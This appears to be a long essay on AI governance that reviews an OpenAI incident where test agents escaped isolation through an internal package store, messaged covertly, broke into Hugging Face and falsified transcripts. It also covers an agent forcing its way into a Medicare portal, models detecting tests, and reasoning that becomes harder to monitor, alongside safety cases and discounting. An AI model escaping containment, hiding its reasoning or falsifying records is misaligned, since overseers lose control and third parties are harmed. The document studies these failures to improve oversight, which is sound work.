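In 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams that include staff from other plants to inspect how each plant is run. The institute grades every plant, the chief executives learn how their peers did, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. Operators accept this because a meltdown at one plant would threaten all of them. Operators worldwide formed a similar association after Chernobyl, but the Fukushima disaster happened even though the plant's operator was a member. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites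 research showing that Japanese nuclear governance before the disaster encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while formal compliance continued.

Like American power companies in 1979, AI developers would suffer from a disaster at another company in their industry. But AI developers compete for the same customers, which the power companies mostly did not, and inspectors from a rival would see valuable secrets. An outside body with its own technical staff therefore seems a better choice than peers to carry out inspections.

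### How OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws when its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the problem began in May, when some agents in training couldn't reach files their tasks required and began leaving notes for one another in an internal store of software packages. Late that month, an internal team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access.

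On 27 June a security alert led staff to a test whose agents were using the store as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. A week later the agents' activity crashed the store. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken control of it, but the leaders handling the response did not know how significant the messages between agents were. OpenAI removed the agents' access, fixed some weaknesses and resumed the cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

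By the next day agents had found new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, after another alert.

OpenAI asked METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, all meant to be isolated. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made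 up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They acted on a false assumption, since many already had answers the scorer would have accepted.

| Safeguard | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Training the model to stay within its task | Some agents declined to take part, but about 700 joined in |
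| Filters against dangerous cyber activity | OpenAI switched them off to measure the models' full abilities |
| Customer-product instructions and automatic review of risky actions | OpenAI did not use them in these tests |
| Monitoring of the models' written reasoning | It did not run on these tests |
| Isolation from other agents and the internet | Agents got round it through the software store |
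| Security alerts | They led to repairs, but OpenAI restarted the tests |
| Escalation to senior staff | The warning from late May did not lead to an earlier response |

This was nominally defence in depth, but much of it was missing during the tests because OpenAI ran them without the protections it gives customers. OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the filters: a filtered test would partly measure the filter. But the isolation then had to contain, almost by itself, models chosen for their ability to break into systems. OpenAI had much less excuse for leaving out monitoring, which would not have distorted the measurement.

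OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, and that the instructions used in ChatGPT can make such behaviour over 100 times rarer. These figures probably overstate how well the safeguards work, because OpenAI improved the monitor after the incident to catch others like it. The monitor may also not be fully independent of the agents. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and a monitor that relies on such records could miss what the agents have hidden.

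The agents' escape fits Perrow's theory well. OpenAI had provided the software store partly as a safeguard, so that agents could install packages without contacting the public internet directly, but it became their main way out. Few people would have predicted that a package store, a shared password and some unsolvable exercises would together lead to an attack on another company.

The weeks beforehand fit high-reliability theory better. Warnings came in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, and the first break-in at Hugging Face came three days after the agents regained internet access. OpenAI could have stopped the tests at any point, though this would have caused some delay. This accident was avoidable, even if Perrow is right that a company that keeps building such systems will eventually have another.

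OpenAI had no risk office outside the research team with the job of collecting such warnings and clear authority to stop the work. It had an internal safety group and a board committee, but neither helps if warnings don't reach them. The company is now drawing up rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, who must respond, and who may stop a test or approve its restart. After the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is an improvement, because on 27 June the default was to carry on. OpenAI also plans two separate layers of network isolation, on the principle that safeguards must be independent.

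METR's investigation was narrower than an air-accident inquiry. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and their scope excluded the earlier training incidents, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text, though METR says that the report mentions any removal important to its conclusions. The investigators admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some judgement calls in the drafting. America's National Transportation Safety Board has less reason to worry about this, because it doesn't depend on an airline's invitation. METR has since called for independent inquiries into the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that a full inquiry could take months and suggests publishing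 narrower findings sooner.

### Two more breaches, and a late email

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had accessed the systems of three outside organisations during tests. According to a summary by Sibenco, a mistake in the set-up had given the models internet access. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had to break through their isolation. The obvious missing practice is a check of the set-up, before the test starts, by someone who did not configure it. Such a check takes little effort, and airline crews do something similar before every take-off.

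OpenAI and Anthropic had related problems in the same year, much as United and TWA had the same problem in the same autumn. If OpenAI's observation from late May had gone into a shared reporting system, other developers might have checked their own tests for unexpected internet access. Anthropic would have had a reason to look, though we can't know whether it would have found its mistake that way.

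The Australian case shows what happens when a company decides for itself when to report. An OpenAI agent without the usual public safeguards was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It read some non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the dates from documents tabled in parliament:

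| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing old runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Officials see the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it |

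The agent's isolation from other people's systems failed in June, and monitoring missed the break-in for almost two months. OpenAI then spent at least 29 days "validating and investigating the facts" before telling the agency, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The government took another nine days to inform its own leaders, partly because officials had rated the incident as low impact. That rating fairly described the damage, but it didn't reflect that an AI agent had ignored a refusal and forced its way into a government system.

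No rule required OpenAI or Anthropic to report incidents to a named recipient by a set deadline. Both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that notification was at their discretion (Reuters, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*).

The government accepted all 18 of its review's recommendations before announcing its planned law. According to Piper Alderman, the review recommends that ministers consider compulsory reporting, with deadlines, of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving agents. It also recommends exploring legal protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and weaknesses, and considering changes to the criminal law for serious misconduct.

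The threat of prosecution could undermine reporting, because a company that fears criminal charges will consult its lawyers before it tells anyone about a near miss. Aviation protects people who promptly report honest mistakes but gives no protection for crimes. Australia could do the same, provided that its law specifies in advance whether a runaway agent counts as an honest mistake or a crime. A company that accidentally gave an agent weak safeguards resembles a pilot who misread a chart, but a company that had ignored three warnings would be harder to classify.

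### What developers promise in their frameworks

Developers also describe their organisational safeguards in their frontier safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve of these frameworks for SaferAI against 65 weighted criteria. They based the criteria on the proposals of Campos and colleagues, who had adapted practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and vague wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm promise. One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two others reviewed the results.

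Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, scored 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The "peer ceiling" in the table is what a company would score if it adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion.

| Area | Median | Highest score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
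| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The gap between the median and the ceiling is widest for governance, which includes the three lines of defence. These practices need no scientific breakthrough, and at least one developer has already promised most of them. Yet seven of the twelve frameworks scored 0% on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also 0%. No framework scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified. For example, nobody had identified the risk of agents coordinating through a software store until May 2026.

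The percentages are low partly because the standard, which SaferAI researchers helped write, is demanding. SaferAI also helped G42 draft its framework, so G42's third place deserves some caution. The study covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. Other graders use different evidence and get different rankings. AI Lab Watch, for example, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

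Most importantly, Stelling and colleagues graded documents, and a company may do more or less than it promises in its document. xAI released Grok 4 without an accompanying report on its tests, although its framework had committed it to sharing the results. The two top scorers are also the two companies whose agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, so neither company's framework was enough to prevent the break-ins. That doesn't mean that better frameworks cause accidents, since both companies run some of the most capable models and both disclosed what happened.

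## Safety cases and the burden of proof

A developer can keep every commitment in its safety framework and still release a dangerous model, because the practices it committed to may not be enough. Several hazardous industries therefore require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An operator that can't make this case is not allowed to run the system.

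### Claims, arguments and evidence

The safety case for a lift might start with the claim that it can safely carry eight people. The evidence might be a test in which the cables held ten times that weight. The argument connecting the two is that the installed cables are of the same type as the tested ones, and that inspectors replace them before they wear out. If the inspections stop, the test result is still correct but no longer supports the claim.

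Larger cases divide the top claim into sub-claims, each with its own argument and evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published AI safety case template for leaving out an argument. The template gives only evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, so a reader can't tell why the test results should rule out an attack that nobody has invented yet.

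A checklist records whether staff took the prescribed steps, but it can be complete even if those steps were the wrong ones. A risk estimate, such as the result of a probabilistic risk assessment, can serve as evidence in a safety case, but somebody still has to argue that the calculation covers the dangers that matter. A system card reports a developer's tests and safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues describe such cards as attempts to set out a model's intended uses and limitations, and find that developers have adopted them unevenly. Even a thorough card can leave readers to work out whether the results show that the model is safe.

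*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system doesn't pose unacceptable risk. A safety case therefore can't replace a decision about how much risk is acceptable.

### Piper Alpha and Nimrod

Britain formally introduced safety cases in its nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Safety cases spread further after the disaster on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea. On 6 July 1988, maintenance workers removed a safety valve from a pump. The night crew didn't know this and started the pump. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died.

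A government inspector had visited the Piper Alpha oil platform the month before the 1988 fire. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded in 1990 that inspection against detailed rules was not enough, and that each operator should have to show the regulator how it controlled its major hazards. Regulations made this demonstration, called a safety case, compulsory offshore in 1992. Railways later needed safety cases too, and high-rise blocks of flats now do. British platforms have had no fire on that scale since, but safety cases may not be the only reason, because operators also fitted better shutdown valves to their pipelines.

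In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. The fire probably started when fuel reached a very hot air duct. The defence company BAE Systems had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet that should have exposed this danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. According to his review, BAE left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified" without telling its customer how many there were. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without properly checking it.

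Haddon-Cave blamed a general assumption that the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown for more than thirty years. The people who wrote the safety case already knew what it would conclude, so they treated it as paperwork, a practice safety engineers call "paper safety".

AI developers face the same temptation, because a company that has paid for a huge training run and planned a release date already knows which conclusion it wants. Feakins and colleagues think current AI safety cases could have this problem, because they mostly start once the model exists and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers test how engines cope with birds, but their case for the engine also includes years of design decisions. For a model, the equivalent might be a decision to leave dangerous biology out of the training data. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects to safety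 cases altogether because he thinks they have bad effects on how people reason. He thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout development. That is a fair description of the ideal, but the Nimrod case was also supposed to work that way and did not.

### How medicines get a licence

Drug companies also have to prove that a drug is safe before they sell it. The United States introduced this rule in 1938, after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred people. In 1962, it responded to the thalidomide disaster by requiring companies to prove that a drug works as well.

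A drug company can test a drug on a sample of people before selling it. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular side effect, the company can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. That still allows up to 1,000 cases among a million patients, so regulators watch for side effects after the launch and can withdraw the drug.

Trials also limit the harm if something goes wrong. In 2006, six volunteers in London became critically ill within hours of receiving a new antibody, TGN1412, at one five-hundredth of the dose that animals had tolerated. All six survived, and nobody outside the trial was in danger.

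An AI developer can likewise release a model to a few thousand users first, which is a sensible way to find common faults. But an AI trial can harm people who aren't taking part, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Unlike a drug, a model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is in a trial.

### Arguing that a model can't do something dangerous

The simplest safety case for a model is an inability argument, which claims that the model is safe because it can't do the dangerous thing. Suppose a developer wants to release a model and argues that it can't help an amateur shut down a hospital's computer network. The top claim is that no amateur who would fail without the model would succeed with it. The case might rest on four sub-claims.

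| Sub-claim | Evidence | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Every practical route to a shutdown includes one of five hard steps | Records of past attacks and specialists' lists of routes | An attacker may find a route that isn't on the list, perhaps through a supplier |
| A model that fails the developer's tests can't help with those steps | Security professionals find the tests easier than the real steps | The real step may have a shortcut that the test lacks, such as an employee who gives away a password |
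| The model fails the tests | It failed 100 attempts, with good tools and extra training | The testers may have missed a better method, or the model may have failed on purpose |
| Nothing after release will change this | The model stays on the developer's servers, where users can't retrain it | Users may combine it with another model, or a thief may copy it |

The top claim needs all four sub-claims, so any one of the objections defeats the case unless the developer can answer it. Even 100 genuine failures do not rule out a low success rate. A model that succeeds 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing all 100 independent attempts. An attacker who then made another 100 attempts with that model would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

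The argument also stops holding as models improve. Suppose, with invented figures, that the hardest step takes a skilled professional 80 hours, that the developer's current model can do tasks of up to 10 hours, and that this limit doubles every four months. The limit reaches 80 hours after three doublings, so the argument will fail for the developer's models in a year. If better tools add one doubling after release, and the tests underestimate the model by a factor of two, only one doubling is left, and the argument lasts four months.

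OpenAI can hardly use this argument in cybersecurity now that it rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical there. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and colleagues describe what a developer could argue instead:

- **Control:** safeguards such as monitoring and isolation would prevent a catastrophe even if the model tried to cause one.
- **Trustworthiness:** the model could cause a catastrophe, but it will behave well.
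- **Deference:** AI advisers that have proved trustworthy judge the model to be safe.

For misuse, the control argument is that filters and account checks will stop malicious users. Testers can attack these safeguards directly, which makes control the easiest of the three arguments to check. Trustworthiness depends on how the model behaves when nobody is checking, so good behaviour in tests is only indirect evidence. Deference requires an AI system that is already known to be trustworthy, so the first such system would need a different argument.

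### What OpenAI and Anthropic do now

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards good results. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity. OpenAI therefore did not propose making a full safety case a condition for training.

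Under the guidelines, the research manager in charge, the head of safety and the chief scientist would each review the documentation and could each veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Managers would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews, and a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover a model's use after training, inside or outside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) reports that the company has since introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release.

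Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls the guidelines a good list but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count a model's attempt to break the rules as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it. Aviation's experience with near misses supports this view.

All three people with a veto work for OpenAI, so the company still judges its own safety. Federal guidance also leaves this judgment to developers. The voluntary practices that three US agencies published on 16 October advise them to start or resume training only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

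Outside assessors could help, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, including METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also by Mowshowitz, describes the terms. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information from their reports, but it can't ask them to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but notes that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. They still give the assessors far more to work with than a finished document, and QinetiQ's review of the Nimrod case went wrong by relying on one.

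Anthropic's pilot risk report of October 2025 examined whether Claude Opus 4 might act against the company's interests in ways that could contribute to a catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the overall conclusion, though not with every step of its reasoning. Anthropic made such reports a regular part of its policy in February 2026, in the same revision that weakened its pledge to pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) links to a redacted version of the August report.

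A risk report assesses how large the risk is, whereas a safety case starts from the claim that the system is safe. An unwelcome conclusion is therefore easier to reach in a risk report, and Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" for a similar reason. But Anthropic still writes the report and decides how to respond to it.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for a law that would take some of these decisions away from developers. Developers would have to assess the risks before training a model or using it internally, and the government could block models that failed independent tests, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). They might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve later ones. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026)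 reports that Anthropic has already begun assessing internal training and use, and that it plans to try a 14-day wait, which is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei suggests for the law.

### Models that recognise a test

A trustworthiness argument relies heavily on tests of behaviour, which are weak evidence if the model can recognise them. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study of covert actions such as withholding information from a user. Training OpenAI's o3 model to avoid such actions cut their rate from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. The researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions, so they couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

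Anthropic found something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the same month. When its researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, it misbehaved more often in some tests.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of situations that it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, then 1,000 tests will reveal one case of misbehaviour on average, instead of the ten expected if it recognised no tests, and there is about a 37% chance that they will reveal none. In a million real tasks, the same model would misbehave about 10,000 times.

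OpenAI's September guidelines recommend tracking how often models recognise tests and setting levels at which training must stop, according to The Indian Express. Tracking is useful as long as the model mentions its suspicions. Developers can also make tests more realistic, but a capable model's ability to spot tests may improve faster than developers' ability to disguise them.

### Reasoning that becomes harder to monitor

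Developers also look for signs of bad behaviour in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. OpenAI calls a model more "monitorable" if a monitor can more reliably detect mistakes and unsafe behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model that writes down its plan to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it.

Training can destroy this evidence. In an experiment published in 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat, and it learned to leave the plans out but kept cheating. The September guidelines therefore recommend not showing the model's reasoning to automated graders.

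This precaution may not be enough. In early September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, then the company's newest model, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed later warned its board that models' written reasoning might become opaque to human supervisors. OpenAI accuses them of sharing sensitive information without following proper procedures, but they say they acted within their role. The two sides seem to agree about the technical problem, since an OpenAI research manager fully endorsed the researchers' recommendations. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, says that models have become harder to monitor as they have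 grown more capable.

The four claims that Apollo will check at OpenAI illustrate how much depends on monitoring:

1. Training did not encourage the models to subvert their developer's intentions.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

If the fourth claim is false, the third is much weaker, because an attempt might have gone unnoticed. A model that hides its reasoning could also hide that it has recognised a test, which would undermine the second claim. A common-cause failure can therefore defeat all three claims, as it can defeat several layers of safeguards. The first claim is the most independent of the four, because Apollo can examine the training data and rewards without relying on what the model writes.

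### Who should have to prove what

If a developer has to prove that a model is safe, uncertainty about the model counts against releasing it, whereas it counts in favour of release if a regulator has to prove danger before it can intervene. Putting the burden on the developer is also fairer, because the developer has the best access to the evidence, chose to create the risk and will earn much of the profit. If OpenAI's on-call staff had needed positive evidence that the test was safe, the agents' unexplained messages would have been reason enough to stop it before the Hugging Face break-in.

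OpenAI now accepts part of this principle. It proposes requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models pass each successive capability threshold, with the test for the first threshold focused on monitorability. A week earlier, Pachocki had called for developers to agree on the monitoring improvements needed for each threshold, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI's account of the trend suggests that a monitorability test would become harder to pass with each new model.

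The main objection is that nobody could meet this burden for AGI. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that few people expect any model to be truly certified as safe, because safety tests rely on lessons from past mistakes. Aviation took decades to learn such lessons. On this view, requiring proof of safety would amount to a ban. Amodei argues that a halt would be neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AGI first.

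Supporters of the burden of proof reply that if nobody can show that AGI would be safe, that is an important finding, because it means the developers don't know whether it would be safe either. A weaker standard of proof wouldn't change that. Similarly, a drug company can't get a licence by arguing that its drug is too difficult to test.

The reply is correct, but it doesn't settle what to do. A failed safety case shows that the evidence is insufficient, not that the system is dangerous, and a government might still let a developer go ahead because it fears a foreign rival more. It should then say openly that it is accepting an unproven risk. Medicine has a procedure for similar situations, which sometimes lets seriously ill patients receive a drug before it is licensed. But those patients agree to the risk themselves, unlike the people at risk from AGI.

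The burden is also easier to meet for a narrower claim. A developer that can't show that a model is safe for public release might be able to show that fifty employees can safely use it for a month on computers with no internet connection. Evidence from that month could then support a case for wider use. This resembles the stages of a drug trial and would let some development continue, provided that the isolation holds.

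Common Dreams quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This puts the burden of proof on the doubters, since Anthropic would continue until it was convinced that AI could not be built safely. A developer that had to make a safety case would wait until it could show that its system was safe. The two rules lead to opposite decisions when the evidence is too weak to convince anyone either way, which is the usual situation with AGI.

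## What long-term orientation means and whether it is owed

Risk limits and safety cases mostly protect people who are alive when a plant starts up. A mistake with AGI could also harm people born long afterwards, or prevent them from being born. Long-term orientation means giving weight to effects decades or more away when making decisions now, and being able to keep to those decisions.

The second half of the definition matters as much as the first. In 1790 Benjamin Franklin set aside £1,000 each for Boston and Philadelphia, to be paid out partly after 100 years and partly after 200. By 1990 the money had grown to almost $5 million in Boston and $2.3 million in Philadelphia (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021, *The Case for Strong Longtermism*). Franklin's foresight would have achieved little if the cities had spent the money early.

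### Forecasts, plans, fairness and longtermism

Suppose a coastal city expects the sea to flood its harbour in 2100. The city has a long-term orientation if it counts the flood in this year's budget and keeps paying for a sea wall after the next election. Forecasting is different, because the city can predict the flood well without spending anything on a wall. A shipping company that designs a terminal to last until 2100 has a long planning horizon, but it may ignore the homes that the terminal's drainage will flood. Fairness between generations concerns who should bear the cost, for example whether today's taxpayers should pay for a wall that mostly protects their grandchildren.

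Longtermism is a moral view about how much the distant future matters. *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Schmidt and Barrett, 2023) distinguishes a weak form, which holds that improving the long-term future is among the key moral priorities of our time, from a strong form, which holds that it is perhaps the key priority. It also separates concern for the next few thousand years from concern for the next millions or billions. Long-term orientation requires none of these views, because a government could give serious weight to the year 2100 without giving any to the year 1,000,000.

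The case for strong longtermism depends on how many people might live in the future. Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate is 100 trillion, and their main one is 10^24. They guess that $1 billion of careful spending on AI safety would cut the chance of an existential catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000. Every $100 would then do as much good as saving 100 lives on the cautious estimate, or a trillion lives on the main one. The same $100 spent on malaria nets saves about 0.025 lives.

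Such large totals come mostly from unlikely scenarios. A 0.01% chance that humanity fills the Milky Way adds 10^32 people to the expected number. Greaves and MacAskill also admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence for the effect of AI safety spending. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were only 0.001%, and $1 billion reduced that chance by only 0.001% of its value, spending the money on malaria nets would do more good, using the cautious estimate of the number of future people. They call this combination of assumptions unreasonable, but acknowledge that this is contentious.

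Thorstad (2021), in *The scope of longtermism*, suggests that longtermism holds for fewer decisions than many of its supporters suppose. Greaves herself, writing with Tarsney in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, says that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view.

### How discounting shrinks the future

Governments usually count later costs and benefits for less than present ones, and the discount rate is the yearly rate at which they do so. At 3% a year, a harm of 100 in a century counts as

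100 ÷ 1.03^100 ≈ 5.2

today. At 1% it counts as 37, seven times as much. Moore (2018) found that most members of the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries, used rates between 3% and 5.5%. At 5.5% the same harm counts as less than 0.5.

There are two very different reasons for discounting. Later people will probably be richer, so losing a given sum will hurt them less. Some economists also count later people's well-being for less simply because it comes later, which they call pure time preference. The Ramsey formula, named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, combines the two:

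discount rate = pure time preference + (η × growth rate)

The number η (eta) sets how fast an extra pound loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, a pound is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. With growth of 2% a year and pure time preference of 1%, the formula gives a discount rate of 3%. After a century of such growth people would be about seven times as rich, so losing £100 would hurt them about as much as losing £14 hurts people now. Pure time preference then reduces that £14 to about £5.

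Discounting future losses because people will be richer makes sense for money but works poorly for catastrophes. A rich person's death is no smaller a loss than a poor person's, and the expected economic growth might never happen if AGI goes wrong. Greater wealth can even make some losses matter more. Summers and Zeckhauser conclude in *Policymaking for Posterity* (2008) that richer descendants may strengthen the case for preserving the natural environment. Political freedom might be similar, since people who had lost it permanently could not buy it back.

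Pure time preference is harder to defend. At 3% a year, one death today would outweigh 2.6 million deaths 500 years from now. Greaves and MacAskill report that almost all moral philosophers favour a rate of zero, and that 38% of the academic economists in one survey of specialists did too. British radiation guidelines cited in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* required at least as much protection for people at any time in the future as for people alive now. But strong longtermism needs a rate of almost exactly zero, because even a modest positive rate makes the distant future count for almost nothing.

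One can also discount future people because they may never exist. If the risk of extinction is 1 in 1,000 a year, there is a 37% chance that anyone will be alive in 1,000 years. Discounting for this risk is reasonable when no one can control it, but misleading when the decision is about the risk itself, because a policy that makes extinction less likely also makes future people more likely to exist.

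### When nobody knows the right rate

Suppose the right discount rate for the whole period is either 1% or 5%, with equal probability. Weitzman (1998) showed in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* that the analyst should average the harm's present values under the two rates, rather than average the rates themselves to get 3%. The effective rate then falls as the harm moves further into the future.

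| Years until a harm of 100 | Value now at 1% | Value now at 5% | Average of the two | Effective rate | Value now at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.5 | 61.4 | 76.0 | 2.8% | 74.4 |
| 50 | 60.8 | 8.7 | 34.8 | 2.1% | 22.8 |
| 100 | 37.0 | 0.8 | 18.9 | 1.7% | 5.2 |
| 200 | 13.7 | 0.006 | 6.8 | 1.4% | 0.3 |

After a century, the 5% case contributes almost nothing, so nearly all of the average comes from the 1% case. The harm is valued at 18.9, more than three times its value at 3%.

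The result depends on the uncertainty lasting. If the rate jumped at random between 1% and 5% every year, high and low years would mostly cancel out, and the harm would count as 5.4. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) used two centuries of American interest rates to estimate the effect of lasting uncertainty.

The French economist Christian Gollier found a puzzle in 2004. The effective rate in the example rises to 4.3% if the analyst averages how much an investment would grow instead of how much a future harm would shrink. Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle together in 2010 by adjusting the probabilities for risk, and agreed that the rate should decline. *Should governments use a declining discount rate in project analysis?* (Arrow, Cropper and colleagues, 2014), which the two wrote with eleven other economists, called the arguments for a declining rate "compelling". Britain's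 Treasury had already adopted a declining rate in 2003, starting at 3.5% and falling to 1% for effects more than 300 years away.

### Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

A government that builds a road in the wrong place can build another, but it can't restore a forest that took a thousand years to grow. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives wrong results if it ignores whether a decision can be reversed.

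Suppose a dam would bring benefits of 100 but permanently flood a valley. There is an even chance that the valley is worth 160 and an even chance that it is worth nothing, and a survey will settle the matter in a year. Building now has an expected value of 100 − 80 = 20, so a government that thinks it must build now or never will build. If it waits, it loses 10 through the delay, but it can build only if the valley turns out to be worthless. Waiting is worth

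0.5 × (100 − 10) + 0.5 × 0 = 45.

The government gains 25 by keeping its options open, even though building would be the right choice if it could learn nothing more. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of being able to act on later information.

The example also shows when waiting has no advantage. If a year's delay meant losing 60 instead of 10, waiting would be worth only 20, the same as building now. If the survey could not settle the question, the delay would be pure loss. And if a neighbouring country could flood the valley anyway, waiting would not preserve the choice.

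All three problems arise with AGI. A pause is valuable if researchers use it to find out whether a model is safe, but less so if they could learn this only by building the next model. A company that waits keeps its own options open, but it doesn't preserve the world's options if a rival goes ahead.

Developers can sort their choices by how easy they are to undo. They can end a training run or withdraw a model that runs on their own servers, but they can't recall a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone may have kept a copy. A decision that can't be undone needs stronger evidence of safety than one that can, even if the expected benefits are the same.

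### The argument for changing institutions

The case for making governance more long-term has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Future people's interests count.
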